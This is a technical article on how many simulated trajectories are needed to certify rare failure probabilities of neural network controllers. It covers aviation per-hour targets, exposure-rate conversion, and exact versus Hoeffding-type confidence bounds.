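# How Many Trajectories It Takes to Certify a Rare Failure Probability in a Neural Control System

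## What it means to certify a rare failure probability

A neural network control system is a physical machine, such as an aircraft, a car or a robot arm, controlled by a neural network. Engineers train the network on examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can check it line by line against a list of requirements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that, in practice, engineers often assure such a component only by evaluating it on data held back from training. Where a failure could kill people, the builder must also show that failures are rarer than an agreed level. This level varies by industry. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) cite one failure in ten thousand items for robots that handle goods and one in a billion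 flight hours for aircraft.

Much of the evidence comes from running the system many times and counting failures. Counting them is easier than working out what the tester can conclude from a count, such as no crashes in a million simulated landings, and how much that conclusion depends on the tester's assumptions about the system.

### The closed loop

Take an aircraft that a neural network lands. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe such a system with four numbers for the aircraft's state: its pitch angle and its three position coordinates relative to the runway. A camera turns the state into a black-and-white image, the network turns the image into a control action, and the equations of flight turn the old state and the action into the next state:

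x(t+1) = f( x(t), NN( C( x(t) ) ) )

x(t) is the state at step t, C is the camera, NN is the network and f is the flight dynamics. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the next image and so the next action. A small steering error at one step puts the aircraft in a slightly different position, where the network may perform better or worse. Accuracy on single images is therefore weak evidence of how well the system lands the aircraft.

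Santa Cruz and Shoukry set two requirements: the aircraft must eventually reach the ground with its pitch level, and it must never pass the end of a 3,000-metre runway. As a running example, suppose a controller of this kind takes over on final approach and issues ten commands a second, and every test stops after 120 seconds. A trajectory (also called a run or an episode) is one complete execution from a random start to that fixed end, and it contains 1,200 decisions by the network. With this time limit, one recording is enough to establish that the aircraft failed to land in time, whereas no finite recording could establish that it never lands.

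A trajectory counts as a failure if it violates the requirement, here by leaving the runway, touching down too hard or running out of time. Engineers choose this definition, and the failure probability depends on it. Designers of collision avoidance systems usually count near misses, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that a near miss is an actual collision below one in ten, so near misses are more than ten times as common as collisions and easier to count.

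### Where chance enters

In the equation above, only the starting state can be random. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds two inputs to the loop at every step: a disturbance to the motion, such as wind, and a set of outside conditions that alter the sensor's reading, such as light and weather. Other traffic is another source of randomness, since the tester can only model how the pilot of a second aircraft on the runway will behave.

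The nominal distribution is a joint probability model of the starting states and disturbances that the builder expects in operation, each weighted by how likely it is to occur there. To produce one landing, a simulator draws a starting position and speed from this distribution, then draws gusts and sensor noise at each step. The network controls the aircraft, and the flight equations determine how it moves. At the end, the simulator records a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the chance of recording a 1, and its value is fixed but unknown.

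The failure probability p also depends on both the controller and the nominal distribution. The same landing controller has a different p at a sheltered inland airport than at a windy coastal one. Testers put very different amounts of work into modeling this distribution. For collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues describe encounter models that researchers fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. These models preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a cruise controller for cars under a uniform distribution over the starting conditions that a simplified model had marked as safe. That is a reasonable choice for trying out a method, but the resulting p is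 not a crash rate on a road.

He and colleagues make a related point about simulators. The p that matters is the failure probability of the real machine in its real surroundings, but simulated trajectories come from an estimate of both. More simulated runs give a more precise estimate of the simulator's failure probability but do not narrow the gap between that probability and the real one.

### Why engineers sample at all

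A proof that no trajectory can fail would make the counting unnecessary, and tools for such proofs exist. They start from the set of all possible starting states, compute a region that contains every state the loop could reach one step later, and repeat the computation from that region. If the regions never touch an unsafe state, the system is safe. But each region has to be somewhat too large, and the excess builds up over the horizon. If a region does touch an unsafe state, the engineer cannot tell whether the system could reach that state or whether the region touches it only because of the accumulated excess.

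*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) shows the current limits of this approach. Four tools were run on twelve benchmark problems, all with networks of at most a thousand neurons. On a quadrotor problem lasting five seconds, or fifty control steps, one tool finished the proof in 33 seconds, another took almost an hour, and a third could not finish. On a spacecraft docking problem lasting forty seconds, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed region "explodes over time", and no tool solved the problem as posed. One tool completed a proof after the range of starting speeds was halved. The landing example has 1,200 control steps, compared with fifty for the quadrotor, and a camera in the loop.

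Verification tools are improving, including for systems that use cameras. On an emergency braking benchmark with greyscale images, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the state space undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of it, and more than 80% on the colour version. Their guarantee holds for the real car only as far as their learned model of the camera is accurate, and results from simulation have the same limitation.

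A second reason, apart from computing time, is that a proof of this kind treats every possible disturbance alike, however improbable. If the wind model allows gusts of any strength, some gust will push any aircraft off any runway, so the correct verdict is "unsafe" even where p is 10⁻¹². Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this by computing an upper bound on the probability of failure without sampling. They divide the state space into cells. For each cell, they assume that the network takes the worst action it could take anywhere inside it, and that each possible outcome of that action leads to the worst cell it could reach. The bound is sound, but both assumptions inflate it. Smaller cells would tighten it, but the number of cells needed grows quickly with the number of state variables.

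So for large networks and long horizons, most testers treat the system as a black box. They feed in starting states and disturbances and observe the output, assuming nothing about the system's internal workings.

### From an estimate to a certificate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides such testing into three tasks, and more recent work such as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) keeps the same division. Falsification searches for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability under the nominal distribution, so that engineers see a crash caused by an ordinary crosswind before one caused by a freak storm. The third task, failure probability estimation,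 is to estimate p itself.

Searching for failures is often the quickest way to show that a controller is flawed, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that the controller is safe. The search algorithm selected trajectories that seemed likely to fail instead of sampling them from the distribution the controller would face in operation, so its hundred thousand attempts without a failure cannot be converted directly into a value of p.

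The basic method for estimating p is Monte Carlo sampling. The tester draws N independent trajectories from the nominal distribution, counts the failures k, and reports k/N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the campaign equals p. The estimate from a single campaign has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/N) around p. The relative error is this standard deviation divided by p, which is close to 1/√(pN) when p is small. If p is one in a million, a million landings give a relative error of about 100%, and reducing it to 10% takes a hundred million landings. For a near-miss probability of 10⁻⁹, Katz and colleagues estimate that billions of simulated encounters are needed, and even four billion would leave a relative error of 50%.

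More sophisticated estimators need fewer runs. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to the outcomes of a small number of tests and estimate the failure probability from the model. They applied it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, as a supplement to certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A failure in this case is a missed runway in one image, which need not cause a failed landing. In their view, estimation accomplishes all three of the survey's tasks at once, because the failures found along the way include the most likely ones.

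Neither a small relative error nor an unbiased method is enough to certify a controller, though. Suppose the landing controller must meet a target ε of 10⁻⁶ per landing, but its true p is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester simulates a million landings and passes the controller if the estimate is at or below the target, which means at most one failure. Two failures will occur on average, but the number varies between campaigns, with about a 13.5% chance of none and about a 27% chance of exactly one. Around four campaigns in ten would therefore pass a controller that fails twice as often as permitted, even though the tester used a sound estimation procedure.

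Certification adds a promise about how often this can happen. From the N trajectories the tester computes an upper bound U by a rule fixed beforehand, and the rule must satisfy

Pr( p ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − β

whatever the true p may be. The tester certifies the controller only if U is no larger than ε. If p in fact exceeds ε, certification requires U to have landed below p, and the rule lets that happen in at most a fraction β of campaigns. A common choice for β is 5%, or 95% confidence.

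Dietrich and colleagues describe "two layers of probability" in bounds of this type, and confusing them causes many misreadings. The inner layer is p, the probability that a single landing fails, which depends on wind, light and the network. The outer layer is β, the probability that the N sampled landings were unusually favorable and so misled the tester. If a test certifies p ≤ 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, the 95% describes how often the test procedure gives a correct bound. It does not mean that the controller fails in 5% of landings, or that its p has a 95% probability of being below the bound, since p is fixed and is either below the bound or above it. To assign a probability to the controller's p, the tester would need a prior belief about it.

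In the example, a million landings cannot certify the controller, even if none of them fails. A controller with p exactly at the target would complete a million landings without a failure 37% of the time, far more than the 5% allowed. About three million failure-free landings would be enough, by the rule of thumb that N failure-free runs give an upper bound of roughly 3/N on p.

### What independence requires

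All of these figures assume that the N trajectories are independent draws from the same nominal distribution. Events within a single landing need not be independent. For example, a gust persists for several seconds, the light hardly changes during an approach, and consecutive camera images are nearly identical. The sample size is therefore the number of trajectories, so a million landings count as a million samples even though they contain 1.2 billion network decisions.

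Each trajectory needs its own fresh draw of everything random. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 landings with each of 1,000 recorded wind histories, changing the starting position slightly each time. If the wind determines whether a landing fails, the million runs provide about as much information as 1,000 independent runs. Simulations on many processors can also repeat the same landings if several machines start from the same random seed.

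The controller also has to stay the same throughout testing. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have to start the count again because the earlier runs tested a different controller. Katz and colleagues report that the tuning of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, alternated between evaluation and adjustment for 15 months, and they list the cost of repeating the validation after every change among the difficulties. Repeating the test on an unchanged controller until it passes makes false certification more likely. With β at 5%, a builder who runs fourteen separate campaigns on an unsafe controller and submits the best one can have an even chance of getting it certified.

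Real flights seldom meet the condition. While developing the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns, choosing geometries in which the aircraft could keep a safe distance. The flights exposed performance problems and helped correct the simulation tools, but they do not count toward N because they were not drawn from the nominal distribution.

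## From a per-flight-hour target to a failure probability per episode

The running example used a target of 10⁻⁶ per landing without deriving it. Aviation regulators usually set limits per flight hour, and the strictest is 10⁻⁹, for failures that would destroy an aircraft. A tester who samples landings, or encounters with other traffic, must convert this limit to a target ε for a single trajectory. The conversion is one division, but it can change the target by several orders of magnitude in either direction, and the tester needs evidence about how airlines will fly the aircraft before relying on the result.

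### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. Its history appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as AC 25.1309-1B, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration describes how builders of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe enough. British regulators started from an accident rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated, roughly, that hazards in the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10% of those accidents, so on the new aircraft such hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical. They therefore assumed that the systems could bring about a catastrophe in at most a hundred different ways, and gave each an equal part:

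10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA calls each of these ways a failure condition. It adopted the British scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers the resulting safety in service acceptable. Because all three inputs are rough, the FAA can still accept a calculated value of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each accumulates 60 million hours. A single condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet, which fits the FAA's description of such an event as one not expected to occur during the life of all airplanes of the type. A hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would produce about six accidents.

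The limit depends on the severity of the failure. The FAA reserves 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions, meaning two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. The limit is 10⁻⁷ if the likely result is serious or fatal injury to a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ if it is physical distress with possible injuries. The failures in the running example may differ in severity, and a tester who counts them together has to hold the total to the strictest limit among them.

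Builders compare the "average probability per flight hour" with these limits. The FAA defines it as the predicted number of times the condition will occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, engineers work out the probability of the condition on a typical flight of average length and divide by that length. Because this is an average, it allows some minutes of a flight to be far riskier than others.

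### Broken parts and design errors

Manufacturers show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by multiplying probabilities that are each large enough to measure, not by flying for billions of hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time and a second fault occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. A catastrophe requires both, so its rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The multiplication is valid only if the two faults are independent, and the FAA asks for separate analyses of anything that could cause both, such as a fire, a shared power supply or the same design mistake in two channels. With narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

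This calculation excludes design mistakes. In the FAA's definitions, errors may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures", and the failure rates being multiplied are hardware failure rates. For errors in requirements, design and implementation, the FAA relies on development assurance, a planned program of work to find and correct them. Exhaustive testing can be enough for a simple system, but the FAA accepts that it may be impossible for a complex one. The builder of a complex system instead follows a development standard (DO-178 for software) whose rigor increases with the severity of what could go wrong. This process produces evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the software, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

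A neural network that steers wrongly in low sun is computing exactly what its training produced, so its mistake is an error in the FAA's sense rather than a hardware failure. Testing the network against 10⁻⁹ therefore applies a number taken from hardware analysis. There is a reasonable case for doing this, because the hourly average counts occurrences of a failure condition, and the FAA's definition of a failure condition includes those caused by errors. Still, passing such a test would not by itself satisfy the FAA, which intends the numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable" and does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient. A network that could crash the aircraft by itself would probably also conflict with the rule against single failures.

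European rules for machine learning in aviation are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. As of September 2026, it had not yet responded to the public comments or published a second proposal for individual areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many neural controllers, only in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

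### The conversion

Suppose the controller faces r episodes per flight hour, the exposure rate, and fails in each with probability p. Over H flight hours, the fleet encounters rH episodes, and the expected number of failures is rHp. Dividing by H gives rp expected failures per hour, which is the FAA's average. The episodes within a flight need not be independent, because expected counts add even when they are dependent.

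The builder rarely gives the whole hourly limit to the controller, because sensors, actuators and other equipment can bring about the same failure condition. If λ is the hourly target and s is the controller's share of it, the requirement is rp ≤ sλ, and the target per episode is

ε = s × λ ÷ r

For simplicity, we allot all of λ = 10⁻⁹ to the controller (s = 1). Three choices of episode then give very different targets. The landing and the encounter each last 120 seconds.

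| Episode | Exposure rate r, per hour | Target ε per episode | Failure-free hours to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One landing per two-hour flight | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 million |
| Each ten seconds of flight | 360 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3 billion |
| An encounter met once per 10,000 hours | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |

By the 3/N rule of thumb, the tester needs about 3/ε failure-free episodes. If each lasts d hours, the simulated time in the last column is

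3d ÷ ε = (3 ÷ sλ) × rd

The product rd is the fraction of all flying time that the episodes cover. Ten-second episodes laid end to end cover all of it, so the fraction is 1 and the total is three billion hours. Five-second episodes would require the same total. Each flight contains twice as many, so the target failure probability per episode is halved and the tester needs twice as many episodes, each half as long.

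Encounters take up only one part in 300,000 of the flying time, so simulating only encounters reduces the simulated hours by the same factor. Engineers similarly multiply a rate by a probability for hardware. If a situation arises at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and the probability of failure within it is 10⁻⁵, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and both factors are large enough to measure.

The saving depends on an assumption about the hours that the tester did not simulate, namely that the controller cannot cause the accident in them. If it can, the requirement becomes a sum over situations,

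r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … ≤ sλ

and each situation needs its own part of the share. Suppose the builder gives 90% of the target to encounters and keeps 10% for ordinary flight. The encounter target hardly changes, at 9 × 10⁻⁶, but the tester now has to show a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the rest of the flying, which would take thirty billion hours of sampling. Only an argument of another kind can remove that burden. For a collision avoidance network, the builder might show that a simple switch blocks its commands until another aircraft comes near.

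### When regulators accept the division

If a failure condition can arise only in one phase of flight, the FAA requires the builder to divide its probability per flight by one hour, whatever the real length of the flight. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁹ per landing. The landing row in the table is arithmetically correct but does not follow this rule. Without the rule, an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights could have landings five times as dangerous as those of an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, and both would meet the same hourly limit.

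The FAA also lets builders account for the rarity of a condition only in some cases. For a condition the aircraft is designed to handle, they should usually assume a probability of 1. For example, builders of an aircraft approved for landing in Category III weather, where visibility is very poor, can't take credit for how uncommon such weather is. They can account for rarity when a system protects against an outside event, such as a gust or a cargo fire. The FAA lists accepted frequencies for some of these conditions, including 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the strongest gusts and turbulence in the design requirements. Builders need statistically valid data or service experience to use a different figure or one for an unlisted condition.

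The same list shows how uncertain exposure rates can be. It gives the frequency of flight conditions that call for a stall warning as both 10⁻² per flight, from in-service observation, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. For a stall-recovery controller, using the lower frequency would make the target per episode 2,500 times looser than using the higher one.

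### Bounding the exposure rate

Because the target is divided by r, underestimating r makes the test too easy to pass. The tester therefore needs an upper bound on r from operating records, just as the simulated episodes provide an upper bound on p. If encounters arrive independently at a steady rate, their number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, and standard formulas turn the observed count into a bound.

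The two bounds have to share the allowed error β. The product of the bounds can fall below the true failure rate only if at least one of the bounds is too low, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their error probabilities. A tester who wants 95% confidence overall might allow a 2.5% chance of error in each bound. The bound from N failure-free runs then rises from 3.0/N to 3.7/N, an increase of 23%.

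The number of extra runs needed to allow for uncertainty in the exposure rate depends on how many encounters the records contain. If they contain 100 encounters in a million flight hours, the estimated rate is one per 10,000 hours, as in the table, and the 97.5% upper bound is only 22% higher. Together with the increase from splitting β evenly, this raises the required number of failure-free runs by half. If the records contain a single encounter in 10,000 hours, the estimated rate is the same, but the upper bound is 5.6 times as high, and the tester needs almost seven times as many runs as the table gives. Splitting β unevenly can reduce the number of extra runs. With the larger set of records, allowing 0.5% for the exposure rate and 4.5% for the failure probability reduces the extra runs from a half to a third of the table's number.

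A harder problem is that the controller may change its own exposure rate. Encounter records come from aircraft flown by existing crews and systems, and a new network that keeps less distance from other traffic will have more encounters. The FAA raises the same concern about hardware. Builders who multiply the probability of a condition by the probability of a failure have to show that the two are independent or account for the dependence. One remedy is to define an encounter by something the controller has little influence over, such as another aircraft coming within several miles. These broader encounters are more frequent, so the allowed failure probability per encounter is lower and takes more trajectories to certify, but the old records can support the exposure rate.

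### Where an episode starts and stops

The conversion also assumes that p is the failure probability over the starting states that occur in operation. This is manageable for a whole approach, because the crew or another system sets up the state in which the network takes over, and recorded flights show how those states vary. For collision avoidance, encounter models based on radar tracks, like those that Katz and colleagues describe, can supply the starting positions and speeds.

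Realistic starting states are much harder to choose for ten-second pieces, because in a real flight each piece begins wherever the controller left the aircraft. Suppose the landing controller lets the aircraft drift one meter sideways every ten seconds. Over a 120-second approach the drift reaches twelve meters, which could put a wheel off the edge of a narrow runway. A tester who starts every piece on the center line sees a drift of one meter and records no failures. To find realistic starting states, the tester has to simulate the earlier pieces as well, which leaves little reason to divide the approach. Splitting methods also divide trajectories into stages, but they start each later stage from states that earlier simulations reached.

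If the test uses the wrong starting distribution, but no starting state is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test, the true p is at most c times p under the test distribution. With c = 10, a certificate for 10⁻⁵ in the simulator supports a claim of 10⁻⁴ in operation. But if the aircraft sometimes starts in states that the test never includes, no finite c exists, and the test places no useful limit on failures that begin there.

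Checking each piece separately can also miss a failure that crosses the border between two pieces. Suppose the aircraft must not be more than twenty meters off its path for eight seconds in a row. If it is too far off for the last five seconds of one piece and the first five of the next, it has violated the requirement, yet neither piece contains a violation. Overlapping the pieces solves this. If a new ten-second piece starts every two seconds, any eight-second violation lies wholly inside at least one of them. But the exposure rate rises from 360 to 1,800 per hour, so the target per piece drops to 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ and the simulated time grows from three billion hours to fifteen billion.

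Encounters also need a defined end. If the simulation stops as soon as two aircraft have passed each other, it misses a later collision with a third aircraft that the avoiding turn brought closer. Longer episodes capture more of these delayed consequences but take proportionally more computation.

### Automatic landing: a limit per event

For the accuracy of automatic landings, regulators skip the hourly figure and set limits per landing. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the builder has to show that a touchdown outside certain bounds is sufficiently improbable. EASA accepts the following probabilities:

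| Event | All conditions vary as expected | One condition at its worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the center line of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

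The middle column gives a target ε in the sense used so far, with wind, weight, guidance signals and equipment tolerances drawn from their expected distributions. These values are far looser than 10⁻⁹, which is reasonable because an aircraft can exceed a limit without crashing. For example, touching down 850 meters along the runway exceeds the limit, but if the runway is long, the aircraft may well stop safely.

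The right-hand column is there because an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. A system that lands well at ordinary weights but badly at the maximum weight could meet the average because few landings are that heavy. EASA therefore requires the builder to hold one condition at its most adverse value while the others vary, and allows an exceedance to be at most ten times as likely as on average. A separate rule for wind accounts for how common the reported wind is.

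EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* does not let builders use the exposure rate to scale failure probabilities by the proportion of landings that are automatic, because an automatic landing has to be at least as safe as a manual one. Otherwise, if crews landed automatically only once in a hundred landings, the conversion formula would permit each automatic landing to be a hundred times as likely to fail.

To show that a system meets these limits, the builder combines analysis, typically by simulation, with flight tests. Flight programs have usually consisted of about 100 landings. Even if these were random draws from the nominal distribution and all stayed within the limits, they could only establish that the chance of an exceedance is below about 3%. EASA instead uses them to check that the simulation matches the real aircraft. The evidence for 10⁻⁶ comes from the simulation, so it depends on the simulation's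 models of the aircraft, the wind and the guidance signals.

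## Bounds from counting failures in independent trajectories

After choosing the target ε, the tester needs a rule for computing the upper bound on p. The simplest rules use only the number of failures among N independent trajectories, so they apply to any black-box system.

### No failures

One trajectory passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent trajectories all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If the controller is not good enough, p is larger than ε, and the chance of a campaign without failures is below (1 − ε)^N. The tester wants this chance of a false certificate to be at most β:

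(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

Taking logarithms of both sides gives N ≥ ln(1/β) ÷ (−ln(1 − ε)). For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε, so

N ≈ ln(1/β) ÷ ε

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, which rounds to the 3 in the 3/N rule. The table gives the number of failure-free trajectories needed for three targets.

| Target ε | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
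| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 13.8 billion |

The required number of runs, N, increases much more slowly with the confidence level than with the strictness of the target failure probability. N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so cutting β, the chance of a false certificate, from one in twenty to one in a million takes 4.6 times as many runs. Making the target a thousand times stricter takes a thousand times as many.

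Assessors of a nuclear reactor used the 99% figure in the top row. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the software that shuts the reactor down when its sensors show danger. The target was fewer than one failure per thousand demands for a shutdown, which was modest because a simpler system without software served as a backup. The utility could simulate representative demands, and it agreed to a test of 5,000 with no failures allowed, slightly more than the 4,603 needed.

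### One or more failures

If k of the N trajectories fail, the tester looks for the values of p that would make so few failures improbable. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the value at which the chance of k or fewer failures is exactly β:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)^(N−i) = β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N trajectories fail. When k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − U)^N = β, the zero-failure bound. Whatever the true p is, U can fall below it only if the campaign produces an unusually low failure count, and counts that low have a combined probability of at most β.

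For rare failures, U is close to a constant divided by N. At 95% confidence the constant is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A tester can therefore still certify the landing controller to a target of 10⁻⁶ after one failure, provided the test plan specified 4.7 million landings and allowed for one failure. Littlewood and Wright's figures for the reactor test at 99% confidence are 6,636 demands with one failure and 18,779 with nine. Even with nine failures allowed, the observed failure rate must be just under half the target.

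A regulator may refuse this option. In the reactor case, the regulator would not license software with a known fault, regardless of the statistics. After a repair, the count starts again unless prior evidence about the repair justifies some credit for the earlier runs.

### Intervals that only approximate the count

Many engineers would instead use the textbook 95% interval, k/N ± 1.96 √k/N, which treats the failure count as normally distributed. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2023) simulated many campaigns with p = 10⁻⁶ and recorded how often each kind of interval contained p.

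| Expected failures, Np | Normal | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

For certification, the normal interval is worse than its 87% coverage suggests, because when it misses, it nearly always underestimates p. When five failures are expected, two or fewer occur in 12.5% of campaigns, and the upper end of the interval is then below the true p. A tester who treated the upper end as a 97.5% bound would be wrong five times as often as intended. If no failures occur, the interval contains only zero.

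Wilson's interval uses the variance that the count would have at each candidate p, instead of the variance at the estimate. This makes it much more accurate, but its coverage can still fall below the stated confidence. With no failures, its one-sided 95% bound is about 2.7/N where the correct value is 3.0/N, so a test designed with it has a 6.7% chance of passing a controller exactly at the target. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval wherever the stated confidence has to hold, and Wilson's elsewhere. Because failure counts are whole numbers, the exact interval usually cannot have coverage of exactly 95%, so it covers p somewhat more often than required.

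Bai and Lam point out that it is circular to justify the normal interval by having observed thirty failures, because inferring from that count that Np is near thirty already relies on the kind of approximation in question. They also study campaigns that run until a fixed number of failures has occurred, which need a different formula because N is then random. The exact interval for this design covers p in almost exactly 95% of campaigns, even with only five failures. The design suits estimation better than certification because the controllers that fail least often take the longest to test. At p = 10⁻⁸, five failures take 500 million runs on average.

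### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs a trillion runs

Another common way to choose N is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent results of any kind that lie between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail results, it limits the chance that the observed failure rate k/N falls short of p by t or more:

Pr( p − k/N ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to β gives t = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), and the upper bound on p is k/N + t. With no failures the bound is t alone, and requiring t ≤ ε gives

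N ≥ ln(1/β) ÷ (2ε²)

The required number of trajectories, N, now scales as 1/ε². For ε = 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, N is 1.5 × 10¹², compared with 3 × 10⁶ from the exact bound. A cluster of 1,000 processors, each simulating 120-second landings at a hundred times real speed, would finish 3 × 10⁶ landings in an hour and would need 57 years to finish 1.5 × 10¹².

The proof of the inequality shows where the extra runs come from. Let X be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For any positive number s, a standard argument bounds the chance above by

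e^(−sNt) × ( E[e^(s(p−X))] )^N

where E denotes the average. Hoeffding replaced that average with e^(s²/8), which is never too small for a result between 0 and 1, and the best choice of s is then 4t. The 8 comes from the largest variance such a result can have, which is 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. A failure with p = 10⁻⁶ has a variance of about 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times less. With a coin's variance, an estimate from N runs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, and it takes 250 billion runs to bring that down to 10⁻⁶. With the true variance, a million runs are enough.

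Keeping the exact average, instead of Hoeffding's replacement for it, leads to the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound. For an observed rate a = k/N below p, the chance of a rate that low or lower is at most e^(−N·D), where

D = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With no failures, a is 0 and D is −ln(1 − p), so the bound becomes (1 − p)^N and matches the exact result. With one failure, the bound requires 5.7/ε runs, compared with 4.7/ε for the exact bound.

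Bernstein's inequality is a compromise that uses the variance σ² directly:

Pr( p − k/N ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −Nt² ÷ (2σ² + 2t/3) )

For pass-or-fail results, σ² is p(1 − p), which is at most p. Setting p = t = ε makes the exponent −3Nε/8, so 95% confidence requires N to be about 8/ε. This is 2.7 times the exact count, but still proportional to 1/ε.

| Bound, with no failures | Runs for β = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻⁶ |
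|---|---|
| Exact, or relative-entropy Chernoff | 3.0 million |
| Bernstein | 8.0 million |
| Hoeffding | 1.5 trillion |

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against Bernstein's inequality for general bounded results because the tester does not know the variance and must assume the worst case. This objection does not apply to pass-or-fail results, because p determines their variance. But a tester who only counts failures does not need the looser bounds, because a computer can solve the exact equation for any k. Bernstein's inequality becomes useful when results carry unequal weights, as in importance sampling, where a version that estimates the variance from the data is available.

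Hoeffding's inequality is a reasonable bound for some problems. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. Roughly twice as many runs may be tolerable. They also surveyed the default methods in statistical model checkers, which are programs that estimate probabilities from random runs of a model. Of eight tools that work with a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those five used Hoeffding's inequality.

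The gap at small probabilities shows up in published software. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) checked whether the output of a small neural network stays within a given region with probability 99.9%. At 99.9% confidence, one of their two methods required 3,800,452 samples and the other 12,510. The first method uses an inequality that has the same 1/ε² form as Hoeffding's but bounds the error for every possible size of the region at once. A tester with one fixed requirement does not need that and can use the zero-failure formula, which gives 6,905 samples.

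### The chance that a good controller fails the test

So far N has been chosen only to limit the chance of passing a bad controller, but the developer also cares about the chance of failing a good one. With N = 3/ε and no failures allowed, a controller with true failure probability p passes with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−3p/ε). If p is half the target ε, the controller passes only 22% of the time. If p is a tenth of the target, it passes 74% of the time, so about one such controller in four fails the test despite meeting the target. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller needs a failure probability about 28 times lower than the target.

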